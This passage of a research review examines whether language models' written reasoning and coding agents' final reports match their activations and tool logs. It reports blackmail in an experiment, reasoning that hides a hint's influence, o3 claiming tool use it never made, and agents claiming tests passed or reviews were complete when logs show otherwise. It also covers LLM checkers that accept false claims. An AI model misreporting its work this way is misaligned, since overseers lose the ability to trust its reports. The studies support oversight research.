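Macar and colleagues also found that the source of an edit matters. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail barely changed how often it occurred. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. This is another reason for caution about *Project Ariadne*, since an agent may disregard a reversed premise simply because it is unlike anything the agent would have written.

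A step can also affect the answer and still be a poor report of what influenced the model. Macar and colleagues collected reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave this reasoning to the same model without the hint. The more of it the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small decisions in the reasoning, such as whether to reconsider.

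### Which answers to count

Researchers often run editing experiments only on questions that the model first answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this can change the result. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right. After an edit that should change the answer, it responds appropriately on 54 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. It scores 90 per cent on the problems it got right, but 74 per cent overall. In general, the gap is

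Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where C is 1 if the original answer was correct and A is 1 if the model responds appropriately to the edit. The covariance is positive when the two tend to go together.

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems, where a program can compute what the answer should be after any edit. For the model GLM-5.3, counting only correct answers raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. The number of operations in each problem accounted for about 43 per cent of that gap, and the rest is unexplained. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved. This ensures that any new errors came from the edits, but it probably makes recovery look easier than it would be on harder problems.

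### What fluency says about truth

Polished sentences are a warning sign in a human think-aloud transcript, but models write them even when imitating people who don't speak that way. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks made by ten students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems, and asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and write the next remark. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model wrote a methodical solution to the whole problem.

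The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. They were even more coherent when the model had more information about the problem and the student's progress. The model also overestimated the students' chance of getting the next step right, putting it at 69 per cent on average, or 83 per cent with the extra information, when they succeeded about 36 per cent of the time. Asking for a yes-or-no prediction reduced the overestimate but did not remove it.

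GPT-4.1 was playing a student in this experiment, so the results do not show whether it describes its own reasoning accurately. The instructions also did not describe how novices talk, and better ones might have made the model sound more like a student. The comparison does show that the model writes smoothly by default. Borchers and colleagues suggest that this style comes from training on expert-written solutions, and that models lack the memory limits that make people pause and break off.

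Those breaks help a listener spot mistakes. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts with 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models. When people got a problem wrong, their transcripts became incoherent and included more remarks about what they did and did not know, whereas the models' reasoning remained highly coherent even when they were wrong.

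A model's stated confidence also gives little warning that its reasoning is wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), models rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 when their reasoning was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. A classifier that used only surface features of the text scored 0.59 at telling right from wrong reasoning, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

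These studies compare fluency and confidence with correctness, which differs from faithfulness. A model that miscalculates and writes down the miscalculation has given a faithful account of a wrong answer. The DeepSeek model that reasoned its way to $20 correctly answered $18, so its account was unfaithful, though it could be just as well written as the first.

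## Stated reasoning compared with activations

When a model corrects a mistake without writing the correction down, the process that produced the right answer took place in its activations. Researchers with access to the model's internals can record these in full, which no one can do for a person. But the record is thousands of numbers for every fragment of text, and the tools for interpreting it can give wrong results.

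### Probes and steering

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. One way to get the weights is to average the activations that come before each of two answers, then subtract one average from the other.

Suppose a network had only two activations just before it started to reason. They average (3, 1) when it goes on to answer yes and (1, 2) when it goes on to answer no. Subtracting the no average from the yes average gives the direction (2, −1). The probe scores a new case by the cosine of the angle between its activations and this direction. The yes average scores 0.71 and the no average scores 0. A new case with activations of (2.6, 1.2) scores 0.62, so the probe predicts yes.

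Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. Subtracting (2, −1) from the new case leaves (0.6, 2.2), which scores −0.20. If the model now answers no, the change affected its answer. Any change that large might have the same effect, so researchers also try equally large changes at right angles to the first.

A linear probe usually uses the activations from one point in the text, while an attention probe combines the activations from everything written so far and learns which points to rely on.

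### When the answer becomes readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention probes to test whether a model's answer appears in its text as early as in its activations. They studied two large reasoning models with public internals, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using questions with four options. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

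The researchers tried to predict each model's final answer from successive points in its reasoning, in three ways:

- An attention probe used the activations up to that point.
- A forced answer came from cutting the reasoning short and making the model choose a letter.
- A reader, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far and named the answer it was heading for, or none if the text gave no clear sign.

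On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. For example, if the reader's accuracy rose from 40 to 95 per cent while the probe's rose from 80 to 95, the gap would be about 0.40. A gap of zero means both rose at the same rate.

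| Model and questions | Gap between probe and reader | Gap between forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing even though its answer can already be read from its activations. In one example, R1 had to choose which of four options gave the meaning of "New World Order". A probe trained on its activations gave one option a probability above 90 per cent from the beginning, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

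The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS. It also depends on the model's ability. For the smallest of four reduced versions of R1, the probe's accuracy on the same MMLU questions started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the instructions. The researchers told the reader not to solve the question and to name no answer when in doubt. A reader allowed to solve easy questions could often have predicted R1's answer before reading any of its reasoning. The researchers also told the models to analyse each question step by step, so a model that went through every option was partly following instructions. The gap shows that someone relying on the text would learn the answer late, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning was for show.

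### Changes of mind in the text

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and change course. If they did this just as often when the probe's confidence stayed steady, the remarks would be only a habit. Boppana and colleagues therefore separated out the MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 responses.

R1 changed course in 2.0 per cent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 per cent of the steps in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6 per cent. Visible changes of mind were about twice as common when the probe was less confident, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, these changes occurred "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. The rates don't support that, and a response could miss the 90 per cent standard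 without any large shift.

R1 also did not consistently reconsider after shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, it was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but not on GPQA. The pattern also changed with the choice of window and threshold. A "wait" is some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but poor evidence that its internal answer changed at that moment.

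### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They gave four kinds of yes-or-no question to five small models not specially trained to reason at length. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. They used a linear probe, built by subtracting averages as in the example above, to read the activations at the last token of the prompt.

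They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model, show how this relates to the usefulness of the reasoning:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
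|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87% | 88% | 2% | 70% |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 90% | 89% | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.956 | 78% | 89% | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65% | 90% | 20% | 38% |

The last two columns each come from 50 questions that the model had first answered correctly. The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning improved accuracy most, as one would expect if the model worked out those answers while writing.

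The researchers then steered the models towards the opposite answer. This often worked, and worked better than changes at right angles to the steering direction, although those also flipped many answers. One model had correctly judged a sports statement about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the statement plausible.

Cox and colleagues take such invented premises as a sign that steering changed the model's answer but left its ability to reason intact. They had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind flipped answers, and rechecked a random sample of 200. In the original classification of that sample, 47 had false premises that supported the new answer, 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had false premises that did not support it. Their interpretation fits the first group better than the last, which looks more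 like general damage and was more common when the steering was stronger.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model towards the word "yes" without changing any earlier decision. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found similar results for decisions about actions. A linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written anything. Steering the model's activations changed between 7 and 79 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision, much as people in the photograph experiments justified choices they had not made.

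### Information that is present but unused

A model may not use information that a probe finds, just as a buyer may open a box and not use the score inside. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, probes could accurately read the count from certain activations in the final layer, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

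To test whether a model uses the information a probe relies on, researchers can remove that information, rather than add a direction, and see whether the model behaves differently. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the task.

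Cox and colleagues used a probe to predict the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B's answers about anachronisms before it began to reason. The probe's AUC was above 0.9, but steering the model along the probe's direction had a negligible effect on its answers. The early signal may have played little part in the answers, or the steering may have been too crude to change them.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that failed steering is hard to interpret. They tested their method just before the model wrote its answer, where steering should have worked easily, but it changed none of 400 answers. They therefore drew no conclusion from their other steering results.

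A cruder intervention did change which candidate answer the model named. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, was solving puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before it named one candidate, the researchers replaced its activations in one layer with those from just before it had named another. It then named the other candidate 70 per cent of the time. Its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any replacement, so the replaced activations apparently had very little effect on the answer.

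Boppana and colleagues found that stopping R1 once their probe was 95 per cent confident preserved 97 per cent of R1's accuracy on MMLU and cut the text by 68 per cent. But the answers in that test came from the probe, so while the result shows that enough information was available early, it doesn't show whether R1 would have used it in the same way.

### When the probe is at fault

A probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe and an attention probe on the same R1 activations. On MMLU, the linear probe's accuracy was 31.9 per cent and the attention probe's was 88.0 per cent. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2 per cent, so the high score did not come from the probe learning to answer the questions by itself. If the researchers had tried only the linear probe, they might have concluded that R1's answer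 could not be read early, and that its written reasoning showed the answer as soon as its activations did.

The attention probe was also sensitive to how it was trained. When the researchers made its adjustments during training 100 times smaller, its accuracy fell to about 25.5 per cent. Han and colleagues had the same problem in some of their tests, where the probes barely learned anything. They discarded those results rather than count them as evidence that the information was missing.

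The opposite mistake is to misread what a successful probe has found. Just before a model writes "B", its activations must lead to "B", even if B won't be its final answer. Han and colleagues tested for this on their puzzles at the point just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, using one probe trained to predict the next name and another trained to predict the final answer.

The first was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent by chance. The second was right 22.1 per cent of the time, barely above the 18.6 per cent expected by chance. Near the end of the reasoning, the final answer could not be read 16 fragments before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but could be read 85.7 per cent of the time one fragment before. A researcher who tested only that last point could think the model had already decided on its answer when the activations only showed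 the word it was about to write.

This does not explain away the results for R1. When Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MMLU, using an attention probe and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, the pattern reversed. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The final answer could be predicted even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent of the time, so it was not just detecting which option was correct.

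The two tests differed in model, task, type of probe and position in the text, and nobody knows which difference reversed the pattern. A study that reports an early answer should at least check whether the probe is reading the next option.

### A commitment or a first guess

Even a genuine early answer could be either a commitment, which the later reasoning will not change, or a first guess, which the model would drop if its reasoning led to a different answer. Easy questions cannot distinguish the two, because sound reasoning leads to the same answer as the guess.

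In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would output. The probe's confidence rose to 90 per cent for an option that would have been correct in Python 2. R1 then considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Well-calibrated predictions made with 90 per cent confidence should be wrong one time in ten, so this error is not a fault in the probe.

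The results for Gemma 2 9B also look more like first guesses. On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and removing the reasoning changed only 2 per cent of answers, but giving the model wrong reasoning changed 70 per cent. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that they are open to revision. On the sports questions, removing the reasoning changed about half the answers, although the probe's early predictions had been good there too. Whatever the probe detected on those questions was not enough for the model to answer reliably without reasoning.

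Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to locate the point at which a guess becomes final. They forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning, and defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. The models often gave a different answer before the boundary, with an average probability of 0.69 in one set of mathematics problems, but the forced answer hardly changed after it, even when the model rechecked its work. Gemma 4 typically reached the boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 per cent.

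The researchers also corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. That supports the idea of a boundary, but the comparison was uneven. In the first condition, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to correct the errors. In the second, the reasoning that had led to the answer was still intact.

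Forcing an answer may also create a commitment that did not exist before. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have kept deliberating if nobody had interrupted it. Similarly, a shopper asked to name a phone after 30 seconds will name one but may still buy another.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with the answer the model itself currently prefers, whether that preference lasts, and what happens under intervention. In its arithmetic tests, probes could read the carried digits throughout the reasoning, but the model's own answer usually became stable only near the end. Three tests would help to separate a commitment from a first guess:

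| Test | Expected from a commitment | Expected from a first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer at successive points | The answer stays the same | The answer may change |
| Supply reasoning that supports another answer | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the reasoning |
| Steer the activations only before the reasoning begins | The final answer changes | The reasoning leads back to the original answer |

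The third test would be the most informative because it lets the model write its own reasoning. It would need questions that the model can solve by reasoning, and a comparison with steering in a direction at right angles to the one being tested. The experiment by Cox and colleagues is not a substitute, because they kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning and answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

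Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct the steps a model took to reach an answer. Knowing when the answer formed does not show these steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute network to imitate much of the model's internal calculation using features, units that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, and how these effects led to the output.

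Such a map describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. So the model seems to have used Texas as an intermediate step, although the map also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

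For 36 + 59, the map showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get roughly 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine only that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

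That explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it includes a carrying step that the map does not show, and it leaves out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, and learned to add separately during training. Nisbett and Wilson similarly proposed that people explain their behaviour with theories common in their culture.

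Claude gave the answer in one word before anyone asked for its method, so this tests an explanation made after the fact. If Claude had worked through the sum in writing, it might actually have carried the 1.

In another example, which does involve a chain of thought, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The map showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division moved the model away from 0.8, and when the user suggested other answers, the model's reasoning ended at those answers. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested. Changing the hint tests its effect in the same way as the experiments with planted causes. The map also shows how the hint affected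 the answer, which researchers could only guess at from those experiments.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from these successes, so the examples can't show how often Claude's explanations are wrong. The substitute network also misses part of the calculation. When Claude gave a value for the cosine without any hint, the researchers found no sign that it had calculated anything, but they could not rule out a calculation that the map had missed. For the same reason, the evidence that Claude didn't carry when adding 36 and 59 is weaker than the evidence for the two paths they found.

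Tracing is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed several hours to understand the map for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a reasoning model's chain of thought can be thousands of words long.

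## Agents' reports compared with tool-use logs

An agent's actions are far easier to follow than its internal calculations, because the tool-use log lists the files it opened and the commands it ran. This log is the closest thing a model has to a search trace. The agent does not normally write the log, but it does write the final message about its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) note in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that developers who delegate tasks often rely on that message and a few spot checks.

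### An agent chooses a supplier

In this invented example, a company asks an agent to choose among three suppliers, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Each supplier has one file for price and one for delivery. The agent recommends Birch and reports: "I compared all three suppliers on price, then checked delivery for the cheaper two." The log contains five lookups:

| Step | File opened | Content returned |
|---|---|---|
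| 1 | Ash, price | £400 |
| 2 | Ash, delivery | 9 days |
| 3 | Birch, price | £430 |
| 4 | Birch, delivery | 3 days |
| 5 | Cedar, price | £520 |

The depth of the search fits the report. The agent opened all three price files, and the delivery files for Ash and Birch only.

The order in the log does not fit the reported procedure. The agent checked delivery for Ash and Birch before it opened Cedar's price file, so it could not yet have learned from the files that these were the two cheapest suppliers. It searched one supplier at a time, which gives a Payne index of +1. Reading the same five files in the reported order would have given −1.

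The agent's stopping point is again consistent with its report. It stopped after reading Cedar's price, as it would if that price had ruled Cedar out. If Cedar had cost £380, stopping there would have contradicted the report, because Cedar would have been one of the two cheapest.

The agent therefore named the right files but described the wrong procedure. That may not matter to a manager who only wants a sensible supplier, but it should matter to an auditor who wants to know whether Cedar had a fair chance, because the agent may have chosen Birch before it looked at Cedar. The auditor can't tell from the log whether this happened, but could test it by lowering Cedar's price to £300 and running the agent again.

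### Plans, logs and final messages

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made this kind of comparison for 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them. For each session, they compared up to three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of what it did, and its final message. They sorted the steps in each record into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the planned steps from the agent's prose and the claims from its final message.

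Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the code and run the tests. It reads two files, edits the code, reads another file and edits the code again, but never runs the tests. Its final message is "I read the settings, edited the code and ran the tests." The three main measures would be:

| Measure | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of logged actions that no claim refers to | 3/5 = 0.60 |
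| Divergence | 1 − LCS(plan, log) / steps in the plan | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| Repair | [LCS(message, plan) − LCS(message, log)] / steps in the message | (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33 |

LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both records in the same order, with or without other steps in between. Positive repair means that the message resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. If the agent had left the tests out of its message, repair would be zero, because reading and then editing appears in both the plan and the log.

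On average, final messages referred to 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. The figure is low largely because of how the researchers counted. Each claim could match only one action, even a claim such as "I read every file in the folder". The median message made four claims and the median session had 59 actions, and four claims could cover at most 7 per cent of 59 actions. The researchers also compared only the last message with the log of the whole session. SWE-chat contains about seven agent messages per session, and the earlier ones may have described the earlier work.

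A second test asked how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the final message. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the reader and listed the types of action that the message implied. The score was

F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions in the log)

where 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The average was 0.20, which is the basis for saying that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. But a low score does not require any mistakes. A reader who lists six actions from a log of 59, all of them correctly, scores only 0.18. The researchers had also told the model not to pad its list. The result shows that a final message is no substitute for the log if someone needs every step, but it says little about whether the message covers what matters.

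The completeness of a message was also only weakly related to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the length of the session and the message.

In the sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. The median was below zero when agents had followed their plans exactly, rose as they departed further from them, and was positive where the departure was greatest. The correlation between divergence and repair was 0.55.

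Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as a drift back towards the abandoned plan, and don't suggest that the agents intended to mislead anyone. It would be a natural mistake for a system that still has access to its plan when it writes the summary. But some of the correlation could arise without any drift, because both measures use the same log. If an agent did almost nothing except read files, its log will poorly match a varied plan, which raises divergence, and a varied message, which raises repair.

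Controlling for the lengths of the three records hardly changed the result, but length doesn't capture how varied the log is. The researchers could repeat the analysis after replacing each session's final message with one from a different session. Any remaining correlation could not be due to agents drifting towards their own plans.

### Summaries and false claims

An agent that reads 55 files and reports only the bug it fixed has written a sensible summary, unless the reader needed to know about those files. Reporting something that did not happen is a different fault, and an agent that rarely omits anything could still commit it.

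In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, the agent reported "All tests pass." Its log contained twelve actions, all of which read files or searched the text of the test files, and none of which ran a test. The tests might have passed if someone had run them, but nothing in the log supported the agent's claim. Another agent reported that it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its last commands had only displayed them.

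The research lab Transluce had already reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have used tools when it had not. OpenAI attributed these claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing the false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists. The researchers gave twelve recent models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. A program then used the logs to work out which files each agent had seen. It counted a file as seen if even one line unique to it had appeared in a tool's output.

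By that lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 per cent. Their final reports on those runs fell into three groups:

| Final report on an incomplete review | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the review was complete | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, but models differed greatly in which fault was more common. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74 per cent of its incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 2 per cent. For Grok-4.6, the figures were 10 and 66 per cent. Not mentioning a gap can be innocent, since a good reviewer may search for likely problems without opening everything, but it is harder to excuse here because the agents had been asked how they scoped the work.

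Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen every file. The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding, so the results do not show how often agents overclaim in everyday work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often coding agents' reports on everyday work contain false or unsupported claims. The researchers checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records of the work and found at least one such claim in 37 per cent. They also classified 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69 per cent of these claims, the agent had overstated what it had achieved.

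Agents made many of these claims alongside real work. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the change the developer was waiting for had not arrived. Another reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" because a health check had succeeded, but that check covered an older version. Anyone who searched these logs for an upload or a health check would have found one, so testing the claims also requires checking where the upload went and which version the health check covered.

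Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a larger collection of 20,574 sessions. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6 per cent of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This figure is a share of objections rather than of all agents' reports, and it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of objections fell, so the growth does not show that false reports became more common.

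These studies of everyday work are not independent. The collection that Tang and colleagues used includes SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from Tang's list. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used a single product, Claude Code.

Admissions of failure may deserve more trust than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building or modifying other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. With so few admissions, their true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

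### Who checks the checker

Comparing thousands of reports with their logs by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models for much of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested how well this worked. Simple text matching could settle some claims, for example by finding a named file in the log. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the rest, and the researchers judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

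| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model found 67 per cent of the claims supported, and the human coder only 36 per cent. They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6 per cent. Given how often each chose "supported", they would have agreed on about 45.5 per cent by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

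(0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so 0.185 is very poor. Most of the model's errors were also wrongly accepted claims. It accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected only 7 that the human accepted. The researchers therefore rightly drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on the full set of claims. Other results, including those on omission, relied less on those verdicts.

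The human judgments are not a perfect criterion either. In an earlier round that included "partial" as an option, 77 per cent of the judgments on the same claims were "partial", so many of the claims were evidently hard to classify as supported or unsupported.

Newer checkers do better. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5. It checks each claim in a report for the kinds of error they had found earlier, and it must cite evidence from the log. They compared it with the same model given only a request to find unfaithful claims.

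| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 91% | 79% |

A strong model with a vague instruction therefore missed two in five unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed about 63 of roughly 480, judging by the published rates. The test covered only claims that the human annotators could settle from the records, so it does not show how the detector handles the others. Some of the detector's false alarms came from its stricter standard of proof. For example, it rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because a successful installation normally creates that file.

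Smyth and colleagues made their model judge's task easier by first using a program to establish which files the agent had seen. The judge then only had to decide what the report claimed about those files. This works well for claims about things a program can count, but it would not help with a claim such as "the bug is fixed".

### Linking each claim to the log

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a prototype that aims to make agents' reports easier for people to check by drawing a graph of the agent's session. A reviewer can start from a claim and follow links back to the files, commands and tests behind it. In one demonstration, the graph showed that an agent passed its first tests, then considered how to handle missing data, and added a fix and a new test. The final report mentioned only one successful test run.

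Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions. They did not measure how often its links between claims and log entries are correct, or whether reviewers who use it catch more errors. A language model chooses those links, so it could make the same lenient mistakes as the judge in the study of 99 claims. For that reason, the system lets reviewers open the original records with one click.

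Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose recording an agent's stated reasons for each step and, separately, its tool calls. Software outside the agent's control would capture the calls, and a program would compare the two records after each session. If the agent reported searching the Montreal region but had sent a request for Ashburn, the program would flag the mismatch. They have begun using a working implementation but have not yet published an evaluation of how well it catches errors.

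*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a system that writes a new explanation from the log and treats the agent's final answer as one more step to compare with the evidence. The system separates evidence that came from tools from statements the agent produced itself. If the supplier agent had noted that Birch delivers in three days, but no file it opened contained that figure, the explanation would treat the claim as the agent's own statement. Human raters and language models judged these explanations more faithful and more complete than those a model wrote when asked only to explain the log. The ratings do not measure how many false reports the system would catch.

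All these systems depend on a person or model interpreting log entries correctly, and consistent labels are weak evidence of that. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) had two separate runs of a language model label the steps in customer-service logs. The labels overlapped almost perfectly, scoring 0.982 out of 1. Merging all the labels into one, which made them useless, raised the score to 0.986. Two runs of the same model can also share the same misunderstanding. The researchers have not yet compared the labels with human ones, and they present the method's accuracy as not yet established.

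### What a log cannot show

An agent may have had information even if the log shows no lookup. If the company's request had already quoted Cedar's price, the agent could truthfully report comparing three prices after opening only two price files. It might also have learned a well-known supplier's prices in training.

A recorded lookup does not prove that an agent used what it found, just as opening a box does not prove that a person used the information inside. In the file reviews, agents failed to report a planted defect 17 per cent of the time even when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tools' output.

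A researcher could test whether a lookup affected the answer by changing what the tool returned. Vispute and Kadam suggest rerunning old sessions with the recorded tool results to compare different models or instructions. The same setup could return a different price for Cedar. The agent would have less reason to correct a changed price in a file than the reversed reasoning steps in *Project Ariadne*, because the price would not look like a mistake in its own thinking.

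Different reasons can also produce identical logs. In an example from Vispute and Kadam, an agent investigating a database failure checks one component. It might be checking every component in turn, or it might have recognised a code in the error message. The log entry would be the same in both cases, so only the agent's own account could distinguish them, and such accounts are open to doubt.

Finally, the log may be incomplete or false. Agents can hand work to other agents, whose actions may go into separate logs. Smyth and colleagues had to combine these logs before they could tell which files a team had seen. Recording software can also miss some kinds of action.

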